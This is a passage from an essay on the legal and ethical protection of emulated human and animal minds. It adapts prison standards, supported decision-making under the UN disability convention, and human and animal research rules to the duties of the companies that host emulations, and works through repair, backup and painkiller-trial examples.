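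In the Portuguese case, the European Court's Grand Chamber extended the duty to voluntary patients across Europe in 2019 but found no breach. The judges suggested that they might scrutinise a hospital more strictly if a court had ordered the patient's detention, a caveat Davidson (2019) calls disappointing. Bartlett (2019), in *The Right to Life and the Scope of Control*, has the opposite concern and questions how a duty to protect life fits with a patient's rights to liberty and privacy. A duty to prevent suicides gives a hospital a reason to lock its doors, and it would give a host a reason to read an emulation's thoughts.

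In Rabone's case, Lady Hale thought the duty to preserve life would not apply to somebody travelling to Switzerland for an assisted suicide, whose situation is very different from that of a patient in a severe depressive episode. Likewise, a host's duty to preserve life should not let it keep running an emulated person who has full capacity, has had time to reconsider, and wants to stop.

### Eight duties for hosts

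The United Nations' *Mandela Rules* give more practical detail than the judgments. The General Assembly adopted them in 2015 as a revision of its minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners. They do not bind states, but several can be adapted surprisingly well into rules about software.

- *Running time.* The host must run the emulation whenever it wishes to run. A prison cannot stop serving meals because its caterer has gone bankrupt, so a host should arrange in advance for another company to take over if it fails.
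- *Memory.* The host must guard the emulation's memories against corruption and never reset them without consent. The Mandela Rules require prisons to keep a secure record of every change to a prisoner's file. The precaution matters far more for an emulation, whose file includes its mind.
- *Edits and copies.* Each edit or copy needs the emulation's specific consent. If a fault leaves the emulation unable to answer, the host may repair it just far enough to ask, as doctors may give an unconscious patient urgent treatment.
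- *Backups.* The host must keep recent backups in more than one place and start one only if the running emulation is lost. Starting one earlier would create a second person.
- *Care.* Prisoners are entitled to the standard of health care available outside, and an emulation would need both technical repairs and psychological help. The Mandela Rules also ban solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row, and define it as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. The limit must follow the emulation's own clock. At a hundred times normal speed, 15 days pass in 3 hours 36 minutes, and an emulation left alone over a weekend would spend 200 days by itself.
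- *Inspection.* Independent inspectors must be able to arrive unannounced, choose whom to interview and talk in private. A conversation over the host's own network would not be private, so the inspector needs an encrypted line that the host cannot read.
- *Complaint.* Prisoners may complain to outside authorities without censorship. A paused emulation cannot complain, so each emulation should send the inspectorate a regular signal, and a missing signal should prompt a visit.
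- *Transfer.* The emulation may move to another host whenever it likes and take all its data with it.

Someone must be able to act for an emulation that cannot act for itself. Valentin Câmpeanu, a young Romanian with HIV and a severe learning disability, died in a psychiatric hospital in 2004 with no relatives who could sue on his behalf. The European Court of Human Rights let a charity bring the case although he had never authorised it. In a passage reproduced by Legal Action Group, the judges stress that people in custody are vulnerable and that the authorities have a duty to protect them.

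Transferring an emulation to another host is the hardest duty to carry out safely, because computers move a file by copying it and then deleting the original. The old host would have to pause the emulation at its request and send the data. The new host would check that the data had arrived intact and start the emulation, which would confirm that it was well. The old host would then erase its file and all its backups in front of an inspector. If the old host restarted its copy before erasing it, there would be two people, and deleting either would kill a person.

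Inspectors should also be able to order that an emulation be moved in an emergency. Under older English fostering rules, described in a judgment published by The National Archives, a council had to remove a child at once if the council's official visitor thought the child's health or safety was in danger. Inspectors should use this power only as a last resort, when the emulation cannot be asked, because an adult who can answer should choose where to go.

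### Where the comparison with detention fails

Detention needs a lawful ground. The European Convention lists six, including a criminal conviction and serious mental illness, and none of them covers keeping somebody because their work is profitable. Romeo never challenged his commitment, so the justices considered only how Pennsylvania treated him inside Pennhurst. A host that met every duty of a good prison except transfer would still be imprisoning someone who had done nothing wrong, and its control could amount to slavery under the 1926 definition. The host therefore needs a separate justification for its control, and the only convincing one is keeping the emulation running safely. That justifies access to the power supply but not to the emulation's correspondence.

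Detention must also be able to end. A released prisoner can walk out of the gate, but even a free emulation has to run on some computer. Releasing an emulation therefore means transferring it to another host that is willing to accept it. If no company were willing, the state would have to provide a host of last resort, or the right to leave would be worthless to the least popular emulations.

Most hosts would be private companies, whereas constitutions and human rights treaties mainly bind states. In 2007, Britain's highest court held that a private care home was not bound by the Human Rights Act, even though a council had placed the resident there and was paying for most of her care. Parliament soon reversed the result for residents in her position. A legislature could avoid that gap by writing hosts' duties into a statute.

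English private law also gives some help. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Non-delegable duty of reasonable care*, a defendant that controls a vulnerable person while performing a function for which it has assumed responsibility can owe that person a duty it cannot pass to a contractor. On that principle, a host that rented its servers from a cloud company would remain liable for the cloud company's carelessness. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court refused to impose such a duty on councils for children in foster care, but it held the council in that case liable for the foster parents' abuse on a different legal ground.

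The American standards are also too low to copy. Under the test in Gamble's case, a host would be liable for ignoring a serious fault but not for carelessly corrupting a year of memories. In Romeo's case, the justices told courts to presume that a qualified professional's decision was valid, partly because staff in crowded institutions must make many decisions quickly. Unlike Romeo, an emulated person could say what treatment they wanted, but if courts deferred in the same way to the host's engineers, an engineer's opinion could replace that person's consent to an edit.

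### Chomanski's alternative

Chomanski doubts that officials would enforce rules like these well. He begins with a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, on which B is vulnerable to A if three conditions hold:

1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. A person who depends on a supplier is less vulnerable if several independent suppliers can provide the thing, if it matters less, or if rules limit the supplier's freedom to refuse. An emulation with a single unregulated host would be extremely vulnerable, since it could not exist without what the host supplies. Friends and airline passengers also depend on other people, but usually by choice, and for less important things or for a shorter time. Chomanski thinks the closest comparison is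 with a very small child, except that the emulation would have an adult's mind and might stay dependent for its whole existence.

Chomanski uses the genie's offer to ask whether anyone may create such a being. If everyone in Balthasar's world is perfectly just, he may accept a child whose mind and life he will control. If nearly everyone is selfish and many people enjoy cruelty, accepting would be wrong, and appointing supervisors would not help because they would be just as bad. Real people fall somewhere in between. A realistic Balthasar probably would not set out to hurt the child, but he might neglect her when her interests conflicted with his, or not know how to help. Chomanski concludes that whether it is permissible to create emulations depends largely on what people will do with their power over them. Institutions should therefore be designed so that everyone involved, including inspectors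 and legislators, benefits from protecting emulations.

Chomanski thinks licensing the creators of emulations fails this test. Some philosophers have proposed licences for parents, and critics reply that politics would shape the standards more than evidence about good parenting. Chomanski expects the same with emulations, especially if making them brought money and prestige. He is also sceptical of review boards, the committees that approve research on people and animals. Some scholars think these boards perform badly, and others say nobody has a workable way of measuring their performance. The second claim supports him less than the first, because boards could work well even if nobody can measure their performance.

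Chomanski's alternative is a market in protection. If emulations can earn money, they will pay for protection, and companies will compete to sell it. An emulation could leave an agency that served it badly, so no single organisation would have complete power over it. Agencies would search for mistreated emulations, since each would be a potential customer, and might even detect secret laboratories by their electricity use. He also suggests letting emulations choose their citizenship, so that countries would offer them good protection in return for their taxes. If a person survives being scanned, she could sign up with an agency beforehand.

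By Chomanski's definition, the market increases the number of suppliers, while regulation limits each supplier's freedom to withhold. An emulation could benefit from both, and the market could not start without some regulation. An agency cannot help an emulation whose host blocks its calls, and a host has little reason to admit an agency's inspectors unless a court can force it to. Emulations would also need the legal rights to make contracts and to leave before the market could work. Chomanski presents his proposal as a sketch, and it has no track record to compare with that of child protection services, which he finds disappointing.

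Competition between countries could also weaken protection. Chomanski himself worries that some might narrow their definition of abuse to attract research, and he is not sure how to prevent it. The outcome would depend largely on who chose the country, because emulations would look for strong protection while hosts might look for weak rules, as some shipowners register their vessels wherever regulation is lightest. Countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. They could similarly bar their companies from buying an emulation's work from a host that had failed an inspection.

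### Who pays for an emulation without income?

A market in protection serves people who can pay, and the emulations that most need help may earn nothing. Sandberg thinks, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which people would then have a duty to look after. Other emulations might lose their wages to cheaper copies of themselves. Countries competing for taxpayers would have no reason to invite either group. Savings might also run out quickly if an emulation is copied. Sandberg asks whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property. If they did, money that could support one emulation for ten years would support ten emulations for a year.

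Whoever starts an emulation chose to create its needs, usually for gain, and should be the first to pay for them. The law could require a deposit before the emulation ran. If running it costs *c* a year and the deposit earns a return of *r* a year after inflation, a deposit of *c/r* would pay for it indefinitely. At £1,000 a year and a 2 per cent return, that is £50,000. If computing costs fell by a fraction *g* each year, a deposit of *c/(r + g)* would be enough, or about £8,300 if costs fell by 10 per cent a year. Regulators should be cautious about assuming that costs will keep falling, because an emulation would stop running if its fund ran out.

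Requiring a deposit for each copy would also make careless mass copying expensive. The deposits would not cover emulations made illegally or those whose funds failed, so taxpayers would have to support them, as they support abandoned children. Emulations with money could still benefit from Chomanski's agencies, as people with police protection benefit from private alarm companies. But the minimum duties and the right to move should not depend on a subscription.

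### Owning the machine

Sandberg suggests reducing a host's power more directly, by giving emulated persons legal protection for the hardware they run on, or outright ownership of it, since it "is in a sense their physical bodies". He also proposes strict privacy, and mentions encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware as technical safeguards. The company would then be more like a landlord who provides a room and electricity. Chomanski replies that the same imperfect people would have to enforce these protections. That is true of a property title, but less so of encryption. If an emulation alone held the key to its data, and the hardware worked as designed, the host could not read or edit its mind even if officials were lazy or corrupt, though the host could still cut the power.

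Ownership has practical weaknesses. Computers wear out, so an emulation without income could end up owning a broken machine. A large emulation might run across hundreds of processors shared with other customers. And a server is not much use to an owner who cannot enter the building where it stands. An emulation might be safer renting its hardware on a long lease, with control of its own encryption keys and a second host ready to receive it. If it rents, the law should protect the lease from sudden termination, and the machine from the host's creditors while the emulation is running on it.

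Holding the only key is also dangerous, because nobody could repair or restart an emulation that lost it. Cryptographers can already divide a key into parts, so an emulation could give a part to each of five people it trusted. Any three of them could restore the key together, but none could do so alone.

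## How can an emulation that needs help still decide for itself?

An emulation's trusted friends could restore its lost key and restart it, but they would not know from the key whether it wanted its damaged memories rebuilt. Most of the rights that a host must respect, such as refusing an edit or moving to another host, depend on the emulation being able to make and express a decision. A corrupted file could leave an emulation with an adult's history and vocabulary but unable to follow a long explanation. Legal systems have usually let somebody else decide for humans in that position, but a treaty that the United Nations adopted in 2006 commits states to helping them decide for themselves.

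### Deciding for somebody else

Under guardianship, a court takes away an adult's power to make some or all legal decisions and gives it to another person. Colombia's version, interdiction, took away nearly all of that power. *Régimen de apoyos en Colombia* (Barreto Montoya, 2025) explains that anyone could apply for it with a clinical history and a medical certificate, and that an interdicted person could no longer make a valid contract. In one case, a family judge put a 16-year-old girl with an intellectual disability under her mother's guardianship so that the mother could have her sterilised. The Constitutional Court blocked the operation because Colombian law forbids sterilising minors, and held that the girl could choose sterilisation herself as an adult.

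Guardians can apply the best-interests test and do whatever would be best for the person, or use substituted judgement and decide as she would have decided. If a Jehovah's Witness is unconscious and bleeding, a doctor who considered only her medical interests would order a transfusion, and one who used substituted judgement would not. English law partly combines the two by using best interests but requiring the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes.

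Substituted judgement depends on how well the proxy guesses what the person would choose. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other proxies predicted patients' treatment choices correctly 68 per cent of the time. Some guardians do not try to guess. *Supported Decision Making in South America* (Vásquez Encalada, Bialik and Stober, 2021) cites accounts of guardians who exploited the people in their charge or ignored their explicit wishes.

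### What Article 12 changes

Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* gives disabled people legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". States must give them access to any support they need to exercise it, with safeguards against abuse. Support must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. It must also suit the person's circumstances, last no longer than necessary, and be reviewed regularly by an independent court or authority.

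Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities does not mention guardianship. When Australia and Canada ratified the treaty, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some cases. The UN expert committee that monitors the treaty rejected that reading in its *General comment No. 1* (2014).

The committee distinguishes mental capacity from legal capacity. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies between people and with circumstances. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and the power to exercise them, for example by selling a house. States have usually taken away people's legal capacity because of a diagnosis, because they made a choice that others thought harmful, or because they failed a test of whether they could understand and weigh the relevant facts. The committee rejects all three grounds. It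 objects that officials apply the test in a discriminatory way, and that the test relies on their being able to assess accurately how another person's mind works.

Engineers could measure how many words an emulation remembers after ten minutes, but they couldn't measure how much weight it ought to give to its job, its temper or its sister. That would be true even if, as a host might argue, they could see exactly how its mind works. The engineers would also be working for the host.

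The committee says states must abolish guardianship, not just offer support alongside it. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others must act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. This resembles substituted judgement, but the committee does not let a court impose a substitute decision-maker on somebody against her will. Its original text defined substitute decision-making by three features: removing legal capacity, allowing someone else to choose the decision-maker, and deciding by objective best interests. Because "and" joined the three, a guardian who faithfully decided as the person would have done might have fallen outside the definition. A 2018 corrigendum changed "and" to "or".

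The committee's comments influence courts and governments but do not bind them. *The Flag of Imagination*, Constantino Caycho's analysis of Peru's reform, notes that the committee had not found any country's law fully compliant. The committee also says that people have legal capacity "simply by virtue of being human", which could be used to exclude emulations. A legislature that wanted to protect emulations this way should therefore write Article 12's rules into its own statute.

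### Emergencies and people who cannot answer

Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015) argue in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* that the general comment threatens the people it is meant to help. If everyone has legal capacity at all times, they write, then involuntary treatment, substitute decisions and the diversion of mentally ill defendants from the criminal courts become indefensible. They think this endangers patients' rights to health, liberty, justice and life. For example, a man in acute psychosis might refuse all food because he believes it is poisoned, or be sent to prison when he needs a hospital.

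The committee answers that states must respect people's decisions even in a crisis, and that forced treatment is ineffective and traumatic. De Sabbata (2020), in *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention*, argues that critics tend to forget the serious faults of the older laws. That is fair, but a nurse still needs to know what to do about the man who is starving. *A Key, Not a Straitjacket* (2020) proposes interim laws that would still permit some coercion but set target dates for ending it.

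The disagreement is narrower when a person cannot answer at all. Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino Caycho (2023), in *La capacidad jurídica en la jurisprudencia peruana*, support the reform but accept that in such cases the supporter makes the decision. They say the supporter still differs from a guardian, who does not have to follow the person's will and preferences. Calling this support is a little misleading, but the difference in standard matters, as it would to the Jehovah's Witness.

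The argument from emergencies is weaker for emulations. A psychiatrist cannot stop a crisis while she looks for her patient's friends, but a host can pause an emulation to stop a fault from spreading. Few emergencies would therefore justify an irreversible repair without the emulation's agreement. But a host could also use an emergency pause to silence a complaining emulation. The law should limit such a pause to a few days and require the host to tell the inspectorate immediately and wake the emulation as soon as its supporters are ready.

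### Peru and Colombia

Peru abolished guardianship on grounds of disability in 2018. Adults can now appoint a supporter before a notary or a judge, and a judge may impose one only when a person still cannot express her will after real efforts to communicate with her. Guardianship remains for some people, including those in a coma who had not already arranged support.

Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino Caycho studied 34 court rulings under the new law and concluded that judges had mostly continued guardianship under another name. Judges imposed a supporter in 24 of the cases, and in 11 of those nobody interviewed the disabled person during the proceedings. When one person told the court they did not want a supporter, the judge asked for a psychiatrist's opinion. When a judge asked another person what they needed a supporter for, they said cleaning, tidying and trips to the beach, so nobody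 had explained what a supporter does. The sample is small, comes from only four of Peru's 34 judicial districts, and leaves out appointments made before notaries, which may go better because the person usually starts the process.

Colombia replaced interdiction in 2019. By 2024, according to Barreto Montoya, people had formalised 11,728 support agreements and 502 advance directives, which work much like living wills. People are using the system, but these figures don't measure whether supporters follow the wishes of the people they support. For *Análisis en la implementación de la ley 1996 de 2019* (2025), Pico Durán and Súa Bernal searched Bogotá's family courts for a support case that the disabled person had started, and found none.

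Research on supported decision-making has mostly measured health outcomes. Francis, Hazelton and Wilson (2024), in *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, reviewed 140 articles on helping patients take part in planning their treatment. Eight of 13 studies of general psychiatric symptoms found significant improvements. Quality of life was better than under ordinary care in one controlled study and no different in six. These results don't show whether support produces decisions that match what people want. Pilot projects in Colombia, Peru and Argentina came closer to testing this, but they had only 59 participants in total and dealt with few decisions that had legal effects. Vásquez Encalada and colleagues add that none of the pilots included anyone with higher support needs. The evidence is therefore thinnest for these people, about whom the committee and its critics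 disagree most.

### A repair that would change its character

Suppose a storage fault damages the part of the emulated bookkeeper that forms new memories. It remembers the dead woman's life and its own first three years, but now forgets most conversations within an hour. It can speak to the outside world only through the host's interface. The host's engineers propose to replace the faulty component with a standard one modelled on other people's brains. They predict that the replacement would make its memory normal again and make it milder, less interested in music and less inclined to argue about its working hours.

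The interface has to be dealt with first, because whoever controls it can change what the emulation appears to want. One of the Peruvian cases shows how easily this can happen. A man with schizophrenia, whom the court found hard to understand, asked somebody to take him home. His brother said he meant their sister's house, as he often did. The brother had applied to be his supporter so that he could collect the man's pension and sell the family home, but the court did nothing to check his interpretation. The emulation should have a direct line to the inspectorate, such as the encrypted one that inspectors need anyway. It would need this even if it wanted no supporter, just as a deaf person may need an interpreter without needing help with decisions.

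The emulation should choose who supports it, and may refuse support or change supporters at any time. It might pick the dead woman's sister. If it has nobody, the state should offer an independent advocate at little or no cost. A supporter can help it obtain and understand information, compare the options, communicate its decision and carry it out. The sister would ask an outside engineer whether a different repair could restore its memory without changing its temper. She would also help it keep a diary, so that on Thursday it could read what it had thought on Monday.

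A tribunal should register the sister as the emulation's supporter, review the arrangement regularly and hear from anyone who thinks she is misrepresenting the emulation. She may have interests of her own, for example if she never liked its temper either. In Peru, some judges sent social workers to visit people with supporters. Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino Caycho point out that these visits may show whether someone is well cared for but are a poor way to detect abuse by a supporter. The tribunal would learn more from recordings of the sister's conversations with the emulation, if the emulation agreed to share them.

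*What counts as its will.* The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes a person's will (her settled values) from her preferences (what she wants at the moment), and would generally follow the will when the two conflict. The distinction is useful if the emulation's answers vary, but the host could also use it to call the emulation's bad temper a symptom of the fault. The bookkeeper's sister could counter that claim by testifying that the bookkeeper had been quarrelsome since she was six.

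Because the emulation forgets, the host could also ask every morning until it agreed. The tribunal should set the number of conversations beforehand, perhaps five over two weeks, and allow the repair only if the emulation consistently accepts it. If the answers are mixed, the host should leave the emulation as it is, since the host can ask again next year but may be unable to undo the repair. A clear refusal should stand even if everyone else thinks it foolish. The committee says that protection from undue influence must leave people free to take risks and make mistakes.

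If the emulation could not answer, the tribunal could use the standard in Peru's civil code, which is based on the person's life history, what she said before in similar situations, what people she trusted know, and her preferences. An emulation made from an adult would nearly always have left such evidence. Emulations that never had adult abilities would have left much less and need separate rules.

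### May an earlier backup answer for it?

The host has a backup of the emulation from the week before the fault. The host could start the backup, explain the problem and ask what to do. The backup's answer would probably predict the damaged emulation's choice much better than a relative's guess would.

In 2004 Dutch doctors described a similar case in a human patient, a man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator let him move but made him manic. With the stimulator off, he was lucid but bedridden. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They had good reason to rely on his answer, because he would live with the result.

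A backup interviewed about a repair would not have to live with the result. It would be a second person, whom the host could not rightly delete afterwards. It might hope to take over the damaged emulation's name, savings and friends, which would give it a reason to recommend a drastic repair or a replacement. It would also know nothing of what had happened since the fault, and the damaged emulation might have made friends or got used to its diary in that time. And a host with nightly backups could pick the one most likely to agree with it, as it could with copies.

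So nobody should start a backup merely to question it. If a copy made before the fault is already running for some other reason, it could give evidence, as a twin might. The damaged emulation could also choose the copy as a supporter, provided the copy gained nothing from the outcome. The copy should not make the decision in either role.

An advance directive would give much of the same information without creating anybody. While it was well, the emulation could record which changes it would accept, and when the instructions should take effect and lapse. The committee wants the writer to decide the timing, so that the directive does not depend on someone else's finding that she lacks mental capacity.

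The directive may still conflict with what the emulation wants now. Philosophers have debated the same problem in dementia. Ronald Dworkin thought that a patient's earlier instructions should prevail, even if she now seemed content, because they expressed the values she had lived by. Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should attend to the patient in front of them, whose interests may have changed. Dresser's position is safer when the emulation refuses a repair, because the repair would change the damaged emulation's character. If the directive forbids a repair that the emulation now accepts, the tribunal should find out why the emulation changed its mind and whether anyone has edited it since it made the directive.

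### When the supporter can edit the mind

The committee criticises the common practice of giving the directors of institutions legal capacity over their residents, because the institution then holds all power over a person. One Peruvian judge did much the same under the new law by appointing the director of a man's shelter as his supporter. The police had found the man injured, and he was able to answer some questions in court.

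A shelter director can pressure a resident, lie to him or keep his friends away. A host could do all of that to an emulation and could also alter what it wants. If the host made the bookkeeper slightly more trusting on Tuesday, the bookkeeper might sincerely ask for the repair on Wednesday. The sister would report that wish accurately and the tribunal would respect it, so the host would have made the decision even though every safeguard had worked.

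Ordinary rules on undue influence would not catch an edit that makes an emulation consent. They cover fear, threats, deception or manipulation in the dealings between two people, and an edit leaves none of these to observe. Nobody who can edit an emulation's mind, or who works for someone who can, should therefore be its supporter, even if the emulation asks for them. The law should also forbid all edits from the day the host proposes a repair until the emulation has decided. An independent engineer should compare the emulation's present state with a sealed record made before the proposal. If the record is missing, or the comparison shows an edit that nobody can explain, the tribunal should treat any consent as invalid.

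The diary needs the same protection. An emulation that cannot form memories would believe whatever it read in the diary about last week, so anyone who could rewrite the entries could steer its decisions without altering its mind. Only the emulation should be able to add to the diary, and nobody, including the sister, should be able to delete a page.

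## Which research rules should cover experiments on emulations?

Scientists might want to experiment on an emulation. They could watch every simulated neuron while a drug took effect, then restore the emulation to its earlier state and run it again without the drug. Human and animal research have separate rules, both written with only living bodies in mind.

### Two sets of rules

The rules for research on humans began with the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. *The Nuremberg Code*, which the judges set out in 1947, makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject has to know the purpose and dangers of the experiment, and nobody may use force or deceit. Researchers may not run an experiment that they expect to kill or disable someone, except "perhaps" when they are also its subjects. Subjects may stop the experiment once continuing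 seems impossible to them.

The main American statement on research with human subjects is *The Belmont Report* (1979), which a national commission wrote for what is now the Department of Health and Human Services. The commission cited the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men with syphilis to see how the disease developed. It said that subjects should be able to withdraw at any time, and that researchers should not choose people because they are easy to reach or manipulate. It also held that brutal or inhumane treatment is never justified.

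The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last revised in October 2024) has similar rules. It also covers research on identifiable human data, so it might apply to an emulation that the law regarded as a file. But researchers would then need consent from the person the file came from, and not from the emulation.

Animals cannot consent, so the rules on animal research try to limit harm. In 1959 the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed the Three Rs: replace animals with other methods where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures so that they hurt less. Governments began writing the Three Rs into policy in the 1990s (Grimm, Biller-Andorno and colleagues, *Advancing the 3Rs*, 2023). The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), probably the most far-reaching law of this kind, adds a harm-benefit analysis, in which officials decide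 whether the expected results justify the suffering.

| | Human subjects | Laboratory animals |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to the experiment | The subject, after learning the risks | Officials, after weighing harm against benefit |
| Who can stop it | The subject | The staff in charge |
| Pain relief | The subject may accept or refuse it | Compulsory, unless it would be worse than the procedure or defeat its purpose |
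| Limit on harm | No expected death or disabling injury | No severe, lasting pain that nothing can relieve, except in emergencies |
| Afterwards | The subject goes home | Staff kill an animal that is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain |

A laboratory may breed a mouse for an experiment, give it cancer, withhold painkillers that would spoil the results and kill it at the end. The rules for research on humans forbid every step of this. But the animal rules also forbid things that people may choose to do. European law bars research on great apes except in special circumstances, while people can volunteer for drug trials and for studies that infect them with malaria. Animal rules would therefore treat emulated persons badly, because they would let laboratories hurt them without their consent and stop them from volunteering for research.

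### A painful test on 200 copies

Suppose a company wants to test a new painkiller on 200 subjects, each of whom must spend an hour in considerable pain, with or without the drug. A retired nurse who has looked after many people in chronic pain offers a scan of her brain. The company models how the drug acts on her neurons so that it can simulate the drug's effects in some runs of the emulation and leave them out of others.

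A researcher following the principle of reduction would use as few subjects as possible. A company could start one copy of an emulation, hurt it for an hour, restore its state from before the experiment and repeat this 200 times. On paper, the experiment would have one subject.

The Directive does restrict reusing an animal. In most cases, the earlier procedures must have been mild or moderate, the animal must have fully recovered, and a vet must have considered its lifetime experience. If the pain counted as moderate, a reset copy would pass easily, because it would have recovered perfectly and would remember no earlier procedure. But the 200 hours of pain would still have happened, and the last hour would have felt as bad as the first. For emulations, reviewers should count hours of pain instead of subjects.

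Many scientists dislike putting so much on one animal, even a mouse. Nuno Franco and Anna Olsson asked people on laboratory animal courses whether it was better to put one mouse through 20 procedures or 20 mice through one each, and 60 per cent preferred to spread the burden. Resetting the copy weakens this argument from fairness, because it never remembers more than one hour of pain, but resetting doesn't reduce the total amount of pain.

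Under the human rules, the company would have to start 200 copies and ask each of them, since the nurse cannot consent for them. If one copy withdrew after twelve minutes, the company would not be allowed to restore it to the eleventh minute and carry on, because a right to withdraw does not protect the copy if the researcher can undo the withdrawal. If the model always responds in the same way to the same inputs, the restored copy would also withdraw again at the same moment. To get a different answer, the company would have to change something, perhaps by using a kinder voice, and it would then be trying to get around a refusal.

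There is a reasonable case for letting a single copy agree to all 200 resets if the test is short and fairly mild, since many patients accept sedatives that leave them with no memory of a procedure. In an interview with Live Science, Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for very painful or even lethal tests if a backup will replace it. He notes that the usual view of self-experimentation rules this out, but that ideas about unacceptable risk have changed over time.

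Repeated resets make consent harder. A copy that has just been reset cannot tell whether this is its first session or its hundred-and-fiftieth, so the company would have to tell it. The Belmont Report lets researchers withhold information only if the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal and, where appropriate, they explain afterwards what they withheld. After a reset, the copy would not remember the session they were explaining. The copy might also decide at the end of a session that it does not want to lose its memory of it, and this refusal should count as much as withdrawing from the experiment would.

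A lethal or disabling test would breach the Nuremberg Code even if the nurse was willing. A scientist who scanned herself and experimented on the copies could not rely on the Code's possible exception for researchers who are their own subjects, because the copies would be other people.

The science also gives the company less reason to use copies than it might think. If the drug's effect varies between people with a standard deviation of *b*, and between runs on the same person with a standard deviation of *w*, the two designs have these standard errors:

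- *n* runs on one person: √(*b*² + *w*²/*n*)
- one run on each of *n* people: √((*b*² + *w*²)/*n*)

Suppose the drug's effect has a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point pain scale between people (*b*) and 1 point between runs on the same person (*w*). Two hundred runs on the nurse's emulation would estimate the drug's effect on that nurse precisely, but they would estimate its average effect on the public with a standard error of about 1.5 points. One run on each of 200 different people would cut the error to 0.13, and even one run on each of ten people would cut it to 0.57.

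Under the human rules, the company would have 200 people to look after when the experiment ended. If the law required a deposit of £50,000 for each copy, the company would pay £10 million. Recruiting existing emulations of many different originals would be cheaper and give better results.

### Does an emulated mouse replace a mouse?

Emulated animals would probably reach laboratories long before emulated persons. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Sandberg, describes a perfect computer copy of an animal as "the ideal lab animal". Researchers could study it without cages and use one scanned mouse in any number of experiments.

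Grimm and colleagues list computer modelling among the methods that can replace animals. The Directive requires researchers to use a satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible, and it protects only "live non-human vertebrate animals" and live cephalopods, such as octopuses. If a court took "live" to mean biological, the law would push scientists to use emulated mice but would not protect those mice.

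Replacement is an improvement because nobody suffers in the animal's place. Cell cultures and liver models meet that condition. A faithful emulation of a mouse may not, so it should count as a replacement only where there is good reason to think it feels nothing. Otherwise Sandberg's rule should apply. He says that pinching the tail of an emulated mouse comes from the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one.

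Using more emulations than animals could also cancel any reduction in suffering. Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter* reports the hope that scientists could study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. If there is a one-in-ten chance that an emulated mouse feels pain as a real mouse does, replacing 40 real mice with 400 emulated ones would leave the expected pain unchanged, and using 4,000 would increase it tenfold.

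Pain relief could make that calculation much more favourable. Researchers could simulate the chemistry of a drug such as morphine, but only if the model included the receptors on which morphine acts. The brain model behind Eon's virtual fly gave every neuron the same settings, so a painkiller would have had nothing to act on. Researchers could instead silence the simulated nerve fibres that carry pain signals from the body, much as a local anaesthetic does. Sandberg also suggests leaving out the pain systems. That would be the safest choice for studying something like how mice see, but scientists would learn little about stress or injury. For procedures like surgery, researchers could pause the emulation.

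Researchers would also need to know that the relief worked. With living mice, they look for signs such as grimacing or hunching. Because a paralysed animal can suffer unnoticed, the European Union forbids giving an animal a drug that stops it from showing pain unless it also gets adequate pain relief. Many brain models have no body and cannot grimace, so any suffering could also go unnoticed. Reviewers should ask for a simulated body, or for a comparison between the model's activity and recordings from real mice in pain. The comparison is weak evidence about feeling, but a more direct test might mean hurting the emulated mouse on purpose. McKeown (2023) discusses a similar dilemma about laboratory-grown brain tissue in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*.

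Failed emulations may need protection most. A laboratory might run hundreds of faulty mouse emulations before one behaved properly, and think of this as debugging. The EU directive on animal research treats breeding an animal as a procedure requiring approval if the animal is likely to be born in pain. By the same reasoning, running an emulation that might suffer should need approval.

The Three Rs help a researcher carry out an experiment humanely, but they do not determine whether it is worth doing. The philosophers David DeGrazia and Tom Beauchamp therefore propose six principles. Three concern the benefit to society and require that no alternative method is available, that the expected benefits exceed the costs and risks to people, and that these benefits justify harming the animals. The other three require researchers to avoid unnecessary harm, meet the animals' basic needs and limit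 how long severe suffering can last.

European law already covers much of this. But the requirement that an experiment have sufficient value would matter more for emulations, because an extra experiment would cost almost nothing and a student could run a thousand emulated mice over a weekend to test a hunch. Basic needs would matter between experiments, when an emulated mouse should have company and somewhere to nest, or be paused.

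### Who reviews the experiment?

At present, a neuroscientist who runs a brain model has no reason to ask an ethics committee about it. In a 2015 blog post, *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, Sandberg explains why this may last. Researchers who treat a simulation as unable to feel save work and avoid arguments at planning meetings, which gives them a motive to keep treating it that way. Size is a poor guide to which models need review. Sandberg is more concerned about CyberChild, a simulated infant with 21 neurons in each brain region, than about a much larger model that did little except solve problems, because CyberChild's many connected regions made it more like a whole organism.

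Whether review protects anyone is disputed, and some evidence supports the scepticism about review boards that Chomanski reports. In 2001, Scott Plous and Harold Herzog published a study in which animal research committees at 50 American institutions judged proposals that another institution's committee had already judged. The second committee agreed with the first about as often as chance would predict. In 2009, undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office sent a proposal for a fictitious and dangerous surgical trial to three boards that review human research. Two rejected it, and one approved it.

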